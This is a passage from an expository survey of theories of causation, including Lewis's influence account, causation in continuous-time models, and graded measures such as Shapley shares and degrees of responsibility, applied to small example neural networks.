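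Defenders of causation reply that people need it to act. Kistler cites the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's argument that only causal knowledge separates effective strategies from ineffective ones. For example, the pendulum formula relates a pendulum's period to its length, and anyone can solve it for either quantity. But lengthening a pendulum slows its swing, while slowing the swing by hand does not lengthen the pendulum. Kistler adds that a formula without causal terms does not show that the theory lacks causal content, because causation may be part of the interpretation people need to apply the formula. To explain how causation can have a direction when the equations are symmetric, one proposal appeals to the universe's very low entropy (roughly, disorder) in the distant past. Another appeals to the perspective of agents, who deliberate about the future and not about the past.

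Russell's objections have little force against causal claims about neural networks, because an experimenter can intervene on any activation and the computation runs in only one direction. For instance, an output of 0.881 from the OR-like network is not enough to determine which of its two units was on. Russell's preference for functions is more relevant, because a function gives the size of every effect. Woodward's definition, as Norton states it, covers only whether there is an effect.

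### Equations without a first step

People who want to keep structural causal models face a more technical problem. In a model with finitely many variables and no loops, they can calculate each variable in turn, starting from the exogenous ones, and always get exactly one outcome. Peters and Halpern (2021) show in *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables* that this can fail when there are infinitely many variables. Their example has an endless series of yes-or-no variables with the equations X1 = X2, X2 = X3, and so on. There is no loop, but the equations have two solutions: every variable is 0, or every variable is 1. In a finite chain, the last variable would get its value from outside the model, and that value would determine all the others.

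Continuous time creates the same difficulty, because there is always another moment between any two. Suppose X1 is the state of a system after one second, X2 its state after half a second, X3 after a quarter of a second, and so on. Each state copies the one before it in time, and the state at time zero is 0. All the later states could still be 1, because none of their equations refers to time zero.

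The usual remedy is to divide time into small steps. Peters and Halpern object that the modeller must then devise approximate equations for each new system, choose a step length, and check that this choice does not affect the results. Engineers do this routinely, but a definition of causation should preferably not require it.

Peters and Halpern propose generalized structural-equation models, which map the conditions outside the system and an allowed intervention directly to a set of possible outcomes, rather than calculating outcomes one variable at a time. The only requirement is that every variable set by the intervention keeps its assigned value. For a system of differential equations, the model has a variable for each quantity at each instant. Its outcomes are the histories that match the intervention, satisfy the differential equations wherever nobody intervenes, and have no jumps except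 those the intervention causes. The last condition excludes a history in which the state, without an intervention, is 0 at time zero and 1 immediately afterwards.

They illustrate this with an electrical circuit in which the charge on a capacitor rises and falls in a wave. The capacitor breaks if its charge exceeds 6, which will happen just after time 4 if nobody intervenes. Resetting the charge to 0 at time 4 only delays the break, because the current is still flowing. Setting the current to 0 at time 4 prevents it, because the charge then never rises above its value at that moment, about 5.7. Halpern's 2015 definition of actual cause, with its conditions AC1 to AC3, carries over almost unchanged, and makes the zero current at time 4 a cause of the capacitor's survival. But the models have no diagram of arrows, so many of the standard tools for analysing structural causal models no longer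 apply.

### A heater with no smallest cause

The definition has trouble with Peters and Halpern's next example, a room with a heater and a thermostat. The room starts at 20 degrees, cools by 0.1 degrees per unit of time when the heater is off, and warms by 0.5 degrees per unit of time when it is on. The heater stays off, so at time 20 the temperature is exactly 18. The heater being off should surely count as a cause of that temperature.

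One candidate cause is the heater being off between times 5 and 6. If the heater had been on for just that interval, the room would have gained 0.5 degrees instead of losing 0.1, and the temperature at time 20 would have been 18.6. The candidate therefore meets AC1 and AC2. But having the heater on for only half of the interval would also have changed the final temperature, to 18.3 degrees, and even a thousandth of the interval would have made a difference. AC3 requires that no smaller part of a cause also meet AC1 and AC2. Every interval has a smaller part that meets them, so no interval is a cause.

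Peters and Halpern avoid this problem by allowing interventions at a single instant. If the heater is set to "on" at time 5, one possible outcome in their model is that it stays on for a while, and AC2 requires only one such outcome. An instant has no smaller parts, so the heater's being off at time 5 is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is its being off at any other instant between 0 and 20. The definition therefore gives infinitely many causes if the model permits instantaneous interventions, and none if it doesn't.

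They believe this solution works for all hybrid automata, a standard class of models that mix continuous change with discrete switches, but they have not proved it. They see no reason why it should work for other continuous systems. They leave open how to define an actual cause when there are infinitely many variables. They suggest that causes might include statements such as "there was some interval during which the heater was off", but do not develop the idea.

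The size of the effect is much easier to state. Heating the room for one unit of time raises the final temperature by 0.6 degrees, and heating it for half a unit raises it by 0.3. If a modeller divides the 20 units into 200 steps, there are 200 minimal causes, each raising the temperature by 0.06 degrees. With 2,000 steps, there are 2,000, each raising it by 0.006 degrees. The modeller's choice of step changes the number of causes but not the rate of 0.6 degrees per unit of time. This is an advantage for a graded account, although the example is an easy one because heating has the same effect whenever it happens.

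### Tracing continuous change to discrete actions

*On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) avoids the problem of the missing minimum by counting only discrete actions as causes. These actions start and stop continuous processes, and a history contains finitely many of them. The paper's example is a nuclear power plant whose core starts at −50 degrees.

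| Time (seconds) | Event | Core temperature | Rise per second afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Pipe ruptures | −50 | 35 |
| 15 | Cooling system fails | 300 | 100 |
| 20 | Someone measures the radiation | 800 | 100 |
| 26 | Someone repairs the pipe | 1,400 | 55 |

The effect to be explained is a core temperature of at least 1,000 degrees, which first occurs at 22 seconds. Khan and colleagues begin by identifying the process under way when the temperature crossed this threshold, which was the rapid heating that occurs when both faults are present. They then identify the action that started this process. That action was the cooling failure, so it is the "primary cause". The rupture also contributed. The radiation measurement is irrelevant, although it was the last action before the crossing.

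Khan and colleagues check the definition with a modified but-for test. An analyst replaces the primary cause with an action that does nothing. If another action then becomes the primary cause, the analyst replaces that one too, and repeats this until no primary cause is left, which removes backups like Billy's throw. They prove that the effect then disappears or the remaining sequence of actions becomes impossible, provided that no relevant process was already running at the start. They acknowledge that this does not prove the definition correct, since a definition under which the last action is always the cause would also pass.

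The definition yields at most one primary cause, which in the power plant is the cooling failure. But the core would have been at 685 degrees at 26 seconds without the cooling failure and at 555 without the rupture, so each fault is a but-for cause of the core being above 1,000 degrees at that time. If the faults had occurred in the opposite order, the rupture would have been the primary cause. The primary cause is the last action that mattered, regardless of how much it contributed.

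The definition does not identify a primary cause in the heater example either. Khan and colleagues prove that an effect has no primary cause if the process behind it was running from the beginning, and the room was cooling from the beginning. They leave indirect causes and compound effects for later work.

### Grit, a graded measure for events in time

Fatemi and Gowda (2024) take a graded approach in *A Dynamical View of the Question of Why*. Their central quantity, the grit of an event, is the minimum probability that the event will occur from the current state, taken over all possible ways of acting from then on. If a car is heading for a wall, the grit of a crash is 0 while the driver can still brake in time, and 1 once it is too late. The corresponding maximum, called reachability, is 1 in both cases if the driver could crash on purpose.

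Grit can be estimated with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions work best. The program loses one point only if the event occurs, so it learns to avoid the event. If its expected loss is 0.3 points when it chooses the best possible actions, the grit is 0.3. This method requires data about how the system behaves but no causal diagram.

A candidate cause is a change in one or more variables over a short time. Fatemi and Gowda divide the expected change in grit, Γ, during that time among the variables x1, x2 and so on:

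E[ΔΓ] = Σj E[∫ μj (∂Γ/∂xj) dt] + ½ Σi Σj E[∫ (σi · σj) (∂²Γ/∂xi∂xj) dt]

In the first sum, μj is the average rate at which xj changes, and ∂Γ/∂xj is how fast grit rises as xj rises. Multiplying them and adding up the products over time gives the contribution of xj's steady movement. The second sum covers random fluctuations, and the σ terms describe their size and correlation. In practice, a computer multiplies each small change in a variable by the average slope of grit over that step.

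The contributions depend on the order in which the variables change, as well as on their starting and final values. Suppose there are no random fluctuations and grit equals x1 × x2, with both variables rising from 0 to 1. If x1 rises first, grit stays at 0 until x2 starts to rise, so x2 gets all the credit. If x2 rises first, x1 gets all the credit, and if they rise together, each gets half. As in the power plant, the later change gets the credit when both are needed, but here the two changes can also share it.

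Fatemi and Gowda tested the method on a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, which tracks blood glucose and 12 other signals. The event was blood glucose falling to a dangerous level, below 70 milligrams per decilitre. In one simulation, the patient took a single dose of insulin and the event occurred at time 312. Estimated grit had jumped between times 180 and 181, and the formula attributed the jump entirely to insulin under the skin, which spikes after an injection. Fatemi and Gowda therefore identified the dose as the cause, about 130 time units before its effect. This makes medical sense because insulin lowers blood glucose, but rerunning the simulation without the dose would test it more directly.

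In another simulation, the patient took several doses and meals. Grit rose between times 180 and 181 and again between 510 and 511, but fell back to its earlier level in between. Fatemi and Gowda conclude that the later dose was a cause and the early one was not. Here their account again gives a yes-or-no answer. To be a cause, a change must finish before the effect begins and must raise expected grit, which must then stay above its starting level until the effect occurs. The contribution of the changing variables must also be positive and outweigh any negative contributions from the others. A change that raises grit from 0.10 to 0.50 can still be a cause if grit later falls to 0.11, but not if it falls to 0.10.

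Grit also gives the wrong answer in a variant of Suzy and Billy's case. Suppose Billy throws first, in a slow, high arc, and Suzy then throws a faster rock that reaches the bottle before his. If nobody can stop Billy's rock in flight, the grit of the bottle's shattering is 1 as soon as he throws. Fatemi and Gowda prove that grit stays at 1 once it reaches 1, so Suzy's throw cannot raise it. On their definition, Billy's throw is a cause and Suzy's is not, even though her rock broke the bottle. They suggest that their approach can handle this kind of preemption, but it fails when the backup cause starts first.

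### Which problems reach neural networks

A feedforward network, in which signals travel only from earlier layers to later ones, has finitely many activations and computes in finitely many steps, so its equations fix a single outcome for every input and intervention. It also avoids the problem of the missing minimum, because any set of activations that meets AC1 and AC2 has finitely many subsets, and at least one of them meets both conditions and contains no smaller set that does. This holds even though each activation can take infinitely many values, because AC3 concerns which variables belong to the cause, not how far they change. The same is true of a language model that writes a finite reply one word or word fragment at a time.

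Strobel and colleagues raise the possibility that, for continuous variables, "minimal" could mean the smallest change. This reading leads to a milder version of the problem. In the AND-like network with a2 on, y is at least 0.5 whenever a1 is at least 0.5. Lowering a1 from 1 to 0.49 brings y below 0.5, but so does lowering it to 0.499 or 0.4999, and there is always a smaller change that works. An analyst can avoid this by ignoring differences below some tolerance.

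The full problem can arise in networks whose internal state follows a differential equation instead of passing through separate layers. As with the heater, there may then be no minimal stretch of the process that caused the output. A digital computer runs such a network by dividing time into steps, which makes the calculation finite, but the number of minimal causes may then depend on the step size.

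Grit has a different limitation. In a deterministic feedforward network, the input determines the output before the first layer computes anything. Unless someone can still intervene, the grit of any output therefore stays at 0 or 1 throughout the run, so no activation raises it. Grit could be more informative about a language model that picks each word at random from a set of likely ones, because the probability of an outcome, such as the reply ending in a refusal, can change with every word.

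## Lewis's theory of causation as influence

By the end of the 1990s, Lewis had decided that asking whether an effect would have occurred without the cause was too crude a test for causation. *Causation as Influence* (Lewis, 2000) asks instead how changes to the cause would have changed the effect. The article condenses lectures he gave at Harvard in 1999, and a longer chapter with the same title (Lewis, 2004) sets them out in full. Both versions assume deterministic laws, so they apply directly to a feedforward network.

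### Why Lewis gave up yes-or-no dependence

Lewis's chains of dependence could not explain why Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter when Billy's rock was close behind. In the 1980s he added quasi-dependence to handle such cases. Suppose Suzy throws exactly as before, but Billy is not there. The shattering now depends on her throw, and the process from her hand to the bottle is the same as in the original case. Lewis reasoned that if one of these processes is causal, so is the other.

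Lewis abandoned quasi-dependence after the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer discovered a kind of preemption called trumping. In Lewis's example, a sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers advance. Either order alone would have been enough, but soldiers obey the higher rank, so the major's order caused them to advance and the sergeant's did not. Billy's rock never reaches an intact bottle, but the sergeant's order may reach the soldiers uninterrupted, through the same process as when a sergeant shouts alone. If so, quasi-dependence would make the sergeant's order a cause too.

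Another problem is that nobody has settled how much an event can change and still be the same event. Suzy's throw is a but-for cause if the shattering is fragile, meaning that any difference in its time or manner would have made it a different event. The same reasoning works well for the outlaw Ned Kelly, who was hanged but would otherwise have died a different death later. Yet people also say that an event could have happened later than it did. Lewis once postponed a seminar talk from October to December instead of cancelling it, because he wanted that very event to take place. Someone who talks like this can hardly add that a delay of a few milliseconds would have made the shattering a different event. Lewis concluded that there is no definite answer ("We just haven't made up our minds"), but a theory based on whether an event occurred needs one.

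The philosopher L. A. Paul proposed that E depends on C if, without C, E would not have occurred at all or would have occurred later. Suzy's throw made the shattering happen sooner and Billy's did not, and we can say this without deciding whether a later shattering would have been the same event. Lewis extended the proposal to effects that would have occurred earlier or in a different manner. He counted the doctors who treated Kelly's wounds as causes of his death by hanging, because they kept him alive until then.

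### Alterations and influence

The extended proposal still depends only on what would have happened without the cause. Collins, Hall and Paul (2004), in *Counterfactuals and Causation*, describe a case where this does not identify the cause. Neurons a and b both send signals to a third neuron, e. The signal from a arrives first and makes e fire, and it also slows the signal from b by a precise amount. If a had not fired, b's signal would have made e fire at exactly the same moment, so removing a changes nothing about e's firing. But if a had fired slightly earlier, e would presumably have fired slightly earlier too.

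It is also unclear what should replace a missing cause. As with the activation of 0.999, the closest alternative to an event would have almost the same effects. Lewis observed that people instead imagine the event completely removed from history, but Collins, Hall and Paul wonder whether that means replacing it with a vacuum. They note that the natural alternative to a firing neuron is an idle one, but say that Lewis's analysis contains no precise rule for choosing such alternatives.

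Lewis's solution was to consider many possible versions of both events, which he called alterations. An alteration of an event E is either a very fragile version of E or a similar but different event that is also very fragile. One alteration of the shattering is the bottle breaking exactly when and how it did. Another is the bottle breaking a millisecond later into more pieces, and Lewis does not have to decide whether this would have been the same shattering.

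C influences E if they are distinct events that actually occurred and the following conditions hold:

- There is a substantial range C1, C2, … of different alterations of C that are not too distant from it, including the way C actually happened.
- Had any one of these happened, a corresponding alteration of E would have happened: E1 for C1, E2 for C2, and so on.
- These alterations of E are not all the same.

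Lewis compares this to exploring an unfamiliar machine by wiggling one part after another and watching what else wiggles. In his theory, C causes E if a chain of one or more steps of influence leads from C to E. He needs the chain, rather than influence alone, because C can influence D, and D can influence E, without C influencing E.

### The cases it was meant to solve

If Suzy's rock had been heavier, or if she had aimed at the neck of the bottle, the shattering would have been different. The same changes to Billy's throw, with hers held fixed, would have made almost no difference. Likewise, if the major had shouted "Take cover!", the soldiers would have taken cover, but a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing.

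Collins, Hall and Paul give a version of trumping with neurons that can fire positively or negatively. A neuron that receives two signals copies the sign of the stronger one. If both signals are positive, removing either makes no difference to the output. But reversing the stronger signal would reverse the output, while reversing the weaker one would not, so the stronger signal is the cause under Lewis's theory.

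These results depend heavily on which alterations count as "not too distant". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if he had thrown it early enough, and the soldiers would have obeyed the sergeant if he had shouted a different order before the major spoke. Lewis has to exclude these alterations as too distant while allowing similar changes to Suzy's throw and the major's order, but he does not supply the measure of distance this requires. He accepts that which alterations count can vary with a person's mood. For example, suppose a fielder catches a ball that was heading for a high wall with a window behind it. Whether the catch prevented the window from breaking depends on whether one takes seriously the possibility that the ball would have cleared the wall.

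An objection from Simon Keller shows how much freedom this gives Lewis. Suppose the sergeant can spot threats more easily than the major, and the soldiers know it. When both men order a retreat, the soldiers take the sergeant's order as a warning and fall back. The sergeant's order caused the retreat, but if the sergeant had shouted anything else, the soldiers would have obeyed the major. Lewis replies that if we hold fixed the soldiers' thought that this is a time to obey the sergeant, a different order from the sergeant would have produced a different response. This gives the right answer, but it is hard to see why someone would hold that thought fixed without already knowing which order was the cause.

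### Degrees of influence and negligible causes

Lewis says that influence comes in degrees "in a rough and multidimensional way". It depends on how many alterations of the cause there are, how far they are from what actually happened, and how far they are from one another. It also depends on how many different alterations of the effect they lead to and how much these differ, either on average or at most. These considerations can conflict. For example, a dimmer that makes a lamp slightly brighter or darker has many small effects, while an on-off switch has one much larger effect. Lewis gives no rule for weighing these considerations, so anyone who wants a single numerical measure has to choose how to weigh them. Lewis didn't need such a measure because he only had to show that Suzy's throw is much more of a cause than Billy's.

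If small differences count, far too many things are causes. The gravity of a distant planet slightly alters the path of Suzy's rock, and so does the gravity of Billy's rock. Lewis first replies that people may ignore negligible differences, just as they may call a box empty when it has a little dust in it. But he recognises that this is not enough. If Billy's rock is almost identical to Suzy's and just behind it, removing her throw could change the shattering by less than some influences that people ignore in other cases.

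Lewis therefore completes his reply by comparing the effects of the two throws. Billy's effect on the shattering may be small even compared with Suzy's small effect. Lewis says that people speak as if one throw were a cause and the other were not, "when really it is a big difference of degree". If Billy's throw did make about as much difference as Suzy's, Lewis would call it a joint cause.

This amounts to a cutoff that moves with the other candidates and with what people are paying attention to. It works well when a large gap separates the candidates' effects. In the OR-like network with a third active unit whose weight is 0.04, turning off that unit changes y by about 0.0001, while turning off a1 changes it by 0.113, so ignoring the third unit seems harmless. But if a network has hundreds of units, each with slightly more effect than the one before, the comparison ranks them without showing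 where the causes end and the non-causes begin. Lewis could say that there is no such point and that only the degrees are real. The word "cause" would then be a convenient simplification, which is a considerable concession to graded accounts.

Neglecting small differences also fails to rule out spurious causes with large effects. In an example from Jonathan Bennett, rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain greatly influences when the fire occurs, but according to Bennett, it is common sense that the rain caused the delay and not the fire. Lewis's theory implies that it caused both.

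### The button and the switchboard

In *Causation, influence, and effluence*, Schaffer (2001) argues that influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for causation. For example, suppose Vic is strapped to a chair and covered with electrodes. Pam is in a room with a single button that will electrocute Vic, and Bob is in another room with a huge switchboard. Pam presses the button while Bob just watches. Pam's action caused the electrocution and Bob's watching did not, even though Bob could have changed the shock in countless ways and Pam could only press the button or leave it alone.

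Schaffer then changes the example so that Pam has almost no influence on the shock. Bob would have stepped in if she had been a millisecond late, and her button began to work only at the moment she pressed it, so she could at most have delayed the shock by a millisecond. Schaffer concludes that Lewis's theory leaves out "effluence", a physical process connecting the cause to the effect. Such a process runs to Vic from Pam's hand but not from Bob's.

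*In defence of influence?* (Noordhof, 2001) answers both parts of the argument. Lewis's definition requires only that some alterations of the effect differ, so a difference of a millisecond is enough, although such a small difference makes Pam's action seem barely worth mentioning. Noordhof also suggests counting a button wired to deliver more current as an alteration of Pam's pressing. If Bob is a bystander, he could have watched with one eye or through binoculars, but operating a switchboard is not a way of watching. If he is instead a backup who is ready to act, Noordhof thinks it less odd to call him a cause.

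In Noordhof's repaired version of the example, Bob is a backup whose controls do not work if Pam presses her button at the moment she actually does, but would have worked at any other time. Bob could not have made a difference at that moment, so his watching does not seem to be a cause. Yet if he had been watching at a slightly different time, he could have changed the shock. To get the right answer, Lewis must count different wiring as a close alteration of Pam's action but a tiny change in the timing of Bob's watching as too distant. Noordhof doubts that any natural measure of distance would give both results. This objection is stronger than Schaffer's because it does not depend on treating the use of a switchboard as a kind of watching.

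### Backups that watch until the end

In an example from Harry Frankfurt, a neuroscientist monitors Jones's brain and will take control if he is about to do something she does not want. He does what she wants, so she never intervenes. Jones's initial brain state was a cause of his action, even though changing that state would not have changed the action. Lewis explains this with a chain of influence. The initial state influences Jones's brain state after the neuroscientist has finished checking. That later state influences the action because she can no longer intervene.

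Jovanović, in *Frankfurt-Style Counterexamples to Influence Theory of Causation*, agrees with Noordhof that a chain like this rescues Lewis from Schaffer's example. Once Bob has seen Pam's signal go past, a change further along the wire would change the shock. Pam's pressing influences the signal, even though the only possibilities are a signal and no signal.

However, Jovanović thinks that another counterexample, which Ned Hall credits to Stephen Yablo, succeeds. Billy throws a Smart Rock, equipped with sensors, a computer and a propulsion system. If Suzy's rock deviated at all during its flight, the Smart Rock would break the bottle at exactly the same time and in exactly the same way. Suzy's rock does not deviate, so the Smart Rock does nothing. It monitors her rock until the bottle breaks, so even the later stages of her rock's flight do not influence the shattering. A real device would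 need time to react, so the last moments of the flight would still have some influence. Jovanović replies that an analysis of the concept of causation should also work under other physical laws.

Lewis could still trace a chain of influence from Suzy's throw to the shattering through the Smart Rock. Her throw influences what the Smart Rock does, and changing what it does while holding her throw fixed would change the shattering. Noordhof says this kind of reply is always available when a backup responds to failure. But the chain would also make the idle Smart Rock's behaviour a cause of the shattering. The theory therefore either fails to count Suzy's throw as a cause or counts the backup it was meant to exclude, so the objection succeeds against Lewis's claim to distinguish the throw from the backup.

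### When two shots collide

The philosopher Michael Strevens offered a counterexample in which both candidates are causes. Sylvie and Bruno fire identical lead balls at a jar. Bruno aims straight at it, while Sylvie aims to hit it after two ricochets. The balls collide in mid-air and exchange paths exactly, so Sylvie's ball shatters the jar and Bruno's flies off. If Sylvie had fired slightly earlier or in a slightly different direction, the balls would have missed each other and Bruno's would have hit the jar just as hers did. Her shot therefore appears to have no influence on the shattering, although her ball caused it.

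Choi (2005), in *Understanding the Influence Theory of Causation*, argues that this counterexample is mistaken because a chain of influence does run from Sylvie's shot to the jar's shattering. Her shot influenced the state of her ball just before the collision, and that state influenced the shattering. If the ball had been slightly heavier at that moment, the balls would still have collided, but the jar would have shattered differently. Choi accepts another of Strevens's objections, that influence is not sufficient for causation, but thinks Lewis can answer it by limiting the theory to concrete events.

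Choi's defence makes Sylvie's shot a cause, but doesn't settle how much of one. Changing the timing, direction, mass or shape of Bruno's shot would have changed the shattering directly. Sylvie's shot influenced it only through a chain, and the link from her ball to the shattering is weak, because changes to the ball's timing or direction would have prevented the collision. A chain seems to be no stronger than its weakest link. For example, a finely adjustable dial that controls a lamp through an on-off relay gives no more control than an ordinary switch. Lewis's theory therefore seems to imply that Bruno's shot was much more of a cause than Sylvie's. Yet it was her ball that hit the jar, and most people would surely consider her shot at least as much of a cause as his.

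Lewis gives no rule for the strength of a causal chain, so a defender could reject the weakest-link principle. But counting alterations measures how many ways someone could have changed the effect, which is not obviously how much an event contributed to it. Schaffer's switchboard example raises the same doubt. Influence is more convincing as a measure of potential control than as a ranking of actual causes.

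### Influence as a response curve

Lewis's definitions are easier to apply to an activation than to a rock. The alterations of a1 being 1 are the other values it could have had, and the distance between two alterations is the difference between their values. The alterations of the effect are the possible values of y. A feedforward network computes in a fixed sequence, so the timing of the output can be ignored. The result is a response curve, like the one that Hitchcock's account gave for the AND-like network. With a2 at 1, that curve was y = s(4a1 − 2), and the curve for the OR-like network is y = s(4a1 + 2).

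| a1 | OR-like: y | AND-like: y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8808 | 0.1192 |
| 0.5 | 0.9820 | 0.5000 |
| 1 (actual) | 0.9975 | 0.8808 |
| 1.5 | 0.9997 | 0.9820 |
| 2 | 0.99995 | 0.9975 |

Lewis's theory doesn't require a cutoff for y. In the OR-like network, neither unit is a but-for cause of y being above 0.5, but both influence y, and by symmetry they do so equally. The theory therefore gives a clear answer in this case of overdetermination, although Lewis considered such cases a poor test of theories of causation.

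How much a1 influences y depends on the range of a1 values considered. One simple measure is the difference between the highest and lowest values of y over that range.

| Range of a1 | OR-like: change in y | AND-like: change in y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.117 | 0.762 |
| 0 to 2 | 0.119 | 0.878 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.878 | 0.878 |

For small changes around the actual value, a1 has about 42 times as much influence in the AND-like network as in the OR-like one. Over the range from 0 to 1, it has 6.5 times as much. Over the range from −1 to 1, which a tanh unit can output, it has equal influence in both networks. These figures describe the same curves over different ranges, so a claim about "the influence of a1" is incomplete without a range.

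Changing the range can also reverse the ranking of two units in the same network. Suppose the OR-like network has another unit, c, with an actual value of 1. It affects the output only through a unit b, which has a weight of −8 in the logit. The value of b is 2c − 5, or zero if that is negative. As c varies from 0 to 2, b stays at zero and y does not change, so c has no influence, while a1 has an influence of 0.119. If the range extends to 3, b reaches 1 and y falls to 0.119. The influence of c is then 0.878, and that of a1 is still 0.119. As in the example of Bob at his switchboard, c did not contribute to the actual output but could have changed it drastically.

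The phrase "not too distant" is too vague to settle whether 3 belongs in the range. A researcher could use the values that c takes on ordinary inputs, but the range then depends on which inputs count as ordinary. Suppose c stays below 2 on English prose and reaches 3 on computer code. Then c has no influence if only prose counts as ordinary, but more influence than a1 if code counts.

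## Ways to measure how strong a cause is

Researchers in statistics, psychology, computer science and game theory have proposed many ways to express the strength of a cause as a single number. Nearly all compare the actual outcome with what would have happened otherwise, but they differ in which alternatives they include and how they combine them. As a result, a1 is a stronger cause in the AND-like network on some measures, in the OR-like network on others, and equally strong in both on the rest.

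### Removing a cause and adding it

Let f(a1, a2) be the network's output, with 1 as each unit's actual value and 0 as its reference value. The two simplest measures are:

- removal effect of a1 = f(1, 1) − f(0, 1)
- addition effect of a1 = f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)

The removal effect is a graded version of the but-for test and measures how necessary a1 was while a2 was on. The addition effect measures what a1 can do alone, so it is a graded version of sufficiency. In the OR-like network, removing a1 lowers y by 0.117, while adding a1 when both units are off raises y by 0.762. In the AND-like network, the removal effect is 0.762 and the addition effect is 0.117.

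The numbers swap because the function s is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. In the OR-like network, turning on the first unit moves the logit from −2 to 2, across the steep part. Turning on the second moves it from 2 to 6, where y is already close to 1. In the AND-like network, the first unit moves the logit from −6 to −2, where y is still close to 0, and the second moves it from −2 to 2, across the steep part. The swap is exact because s is symmetrical, so a step from −6 to −2 changes y by as much as a step from 2 to 6.

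Each of these effects is exactly 4 on the logit scale. The units of the OR-like network look redundant if an analyst considers only y, because removing either one lowers y by 0.117 but removing both lowers it by 0.878. Removing one lowers the logit by 4 and removing both lowers it by 8, so each unit contributes the same amount whether or not the other is on. The apparent redundancy comes entirely from the final step, which converts the logit into a value between 0 and 1.

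Switching to logits does not always make effects additive. Suppose a1 and a2 feed a hidden unit h = max(0, a1 + a2 − 1), and the logit is 8h − 4. The logit is 4 when both units are on and −4 otherwise, so a1 has a removal effect of 8 and an addition effect of 0. No other output scale can make these effects equal, because turning on one unit alone does not change the output.

### Shapley shares

Removal effects rarely add up to the total. In the AND-like network, the two removal effects sum to 1.523, although turning off both units lowers y by only 0.878. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved a similar problem in 1953, when he worked out how to divide the winnings of a coalition among its members. Applied to a network, his method turns the units on one at a time, records how much each one raises the output when it joins, and averages over every possible order. For n units, the share of unit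 i is

φi = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S and i on) − f(S on)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other units, and |S| is the number of units in S. With two units, this is the average of the removal and addition effects, so a1 has a share of 0.439 in both networks. The shares of a1 and a2 always add up to the full 0.878.

Averaging hides the difference between a network in which either unit alone is almost enough and one that needs both. The shares also depend on how the analyst divides the network into units. If two units with weights of 2 replace a2 in the OR-like network, a1's share rises from 0.439 to 0.453, although a1 and the total effect are unchanged. The number of sets doubles with every extra unit, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical.

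### Slopes

A derivative measures how steeply the output responds to a very small change. In both example networks, the derivative of y with respect to a1 is 4y(1 − y), which is 0.010 in the OR-like network and 0.420 in the AND-like one.

Analysts often multiply the derivative by the activation to estimate the removal effect. This assumes that the slope stays the same as the activation falls to zero. Since a1 is 1, the products equal the derivatives, 0.010 and 0.420. Both are lower than the true removal effects, 0.117 and 0.762, because the slope at a1 = 1 doesn't reflect how the curve gets steeper as a1 falls (in the AND-like network it flattens again below 0.5). The estimate is exact for the logit, which is a straight-line function of a1.

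The derivative is still the right measure of what a slight adjustment would do. But it can be near zero for a unit that has helped push the output close to its maximum, so a small derivative is poor evidence that the unit contributed little.

### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, build a graded measure, called degree of responsibility, on the 2001 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition. The degree is 0 for anything that is not a cause and 1/(k + 1) for a cause, where k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to be changed before the effect depended on that cause.

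If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six votes for the winner was decisive, so each of those voters has a responsibility of 1. If the result is 11–0, five others would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. Suzy's throw has a responsibility of 1/2 for the shattering, because one change, Billy not throwing, would make the shattering depend on her throw. Billy's throw has a responsibility of 0.

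These degrees add up to 6 in the close election and 11/6 in the unanimous one, so they are not shares of a whole. Shapley shares would be 1/6 per voter in the close election and 1/11 in the unanimous one, adding up to 1 in both.

The measure matches some of the ways people assign responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of relevant social science, reports that Gerstenberg and Lagnado tested it with a game in which groups of people counted triangles. The measure predicted participants' judgements better than either a simple counterfactual test or a measure of how far each player's count was from the correct number.

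Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which is the responsibility someone should have expected to bear, given what they knew. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

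When the effect is that y is above 0.5, a1 has a responsibility of 1 in the AND-like network and 1/2 in the OR-like network, where a1 matters only if a2 is off. Like the definitions it builds on, responsibility depends on the cutoff. If the cutoff is raised to 0.9, a1's responsibility in the OR-like network rises to 1.

The measure also depends on how many variables must change but not on how much they change, so it works badly for continuous activations. If the OR-like network has a third unit with a weight of 0.04, that unit becomes decisive for y being above 0.5 after a1 and a2 are both changed, so its responsibility is 1/3. This is two-thirds of a1's responsibility, although the third unit's removal effect is less than a thousandth of a1's.

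### Probabilities of causing an effect

If the outcome is partly random, an analyst can measure a cause by how much it changes the outcome's probability. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined two such measures, which Chaoge, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes*, write as follows:

- probability of necessity = P(Y(0) = 0 | Z = 1, Y = 1)
- probability of sufficiency = P(Y(1) = 1 | Z = 0, Y = 0)

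Here Z is the cause, Y is the effect, Y(0) is the outcome without the cause, and Y(1) is the outcome with it. The probability of necessity is the chance that, in a case where both cause and effect occurred, the effect would not have occurred without the cause. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that, in a case where neither occurred, the cause would have produced the effect.

The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency can be calculated for the example networks if a program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" when the number is below y. Unit a2 stays on in both networks. In the OR-like network, y is 0.998 with a1 on and 0.881 with it off, so a1 changes the answer only for draws between those two numbers. These draws make up 11.7 per cent of the draws that lead to "yes" with a1 on, so the probability of necessity is 0.117. They also make up 97.9 per cent of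 the draws that lead to "no" with a1 off, so the probability of sufficiency is 0.979. In the AND-like network, both probabilities are 0.865.

The psychologist Patricia Cheng arrived at a closely related measure, called causal power, while studying how people learn about causes:

causal power = [P(E | C) − P(E | not C)] / [1 − P(E | not C)]

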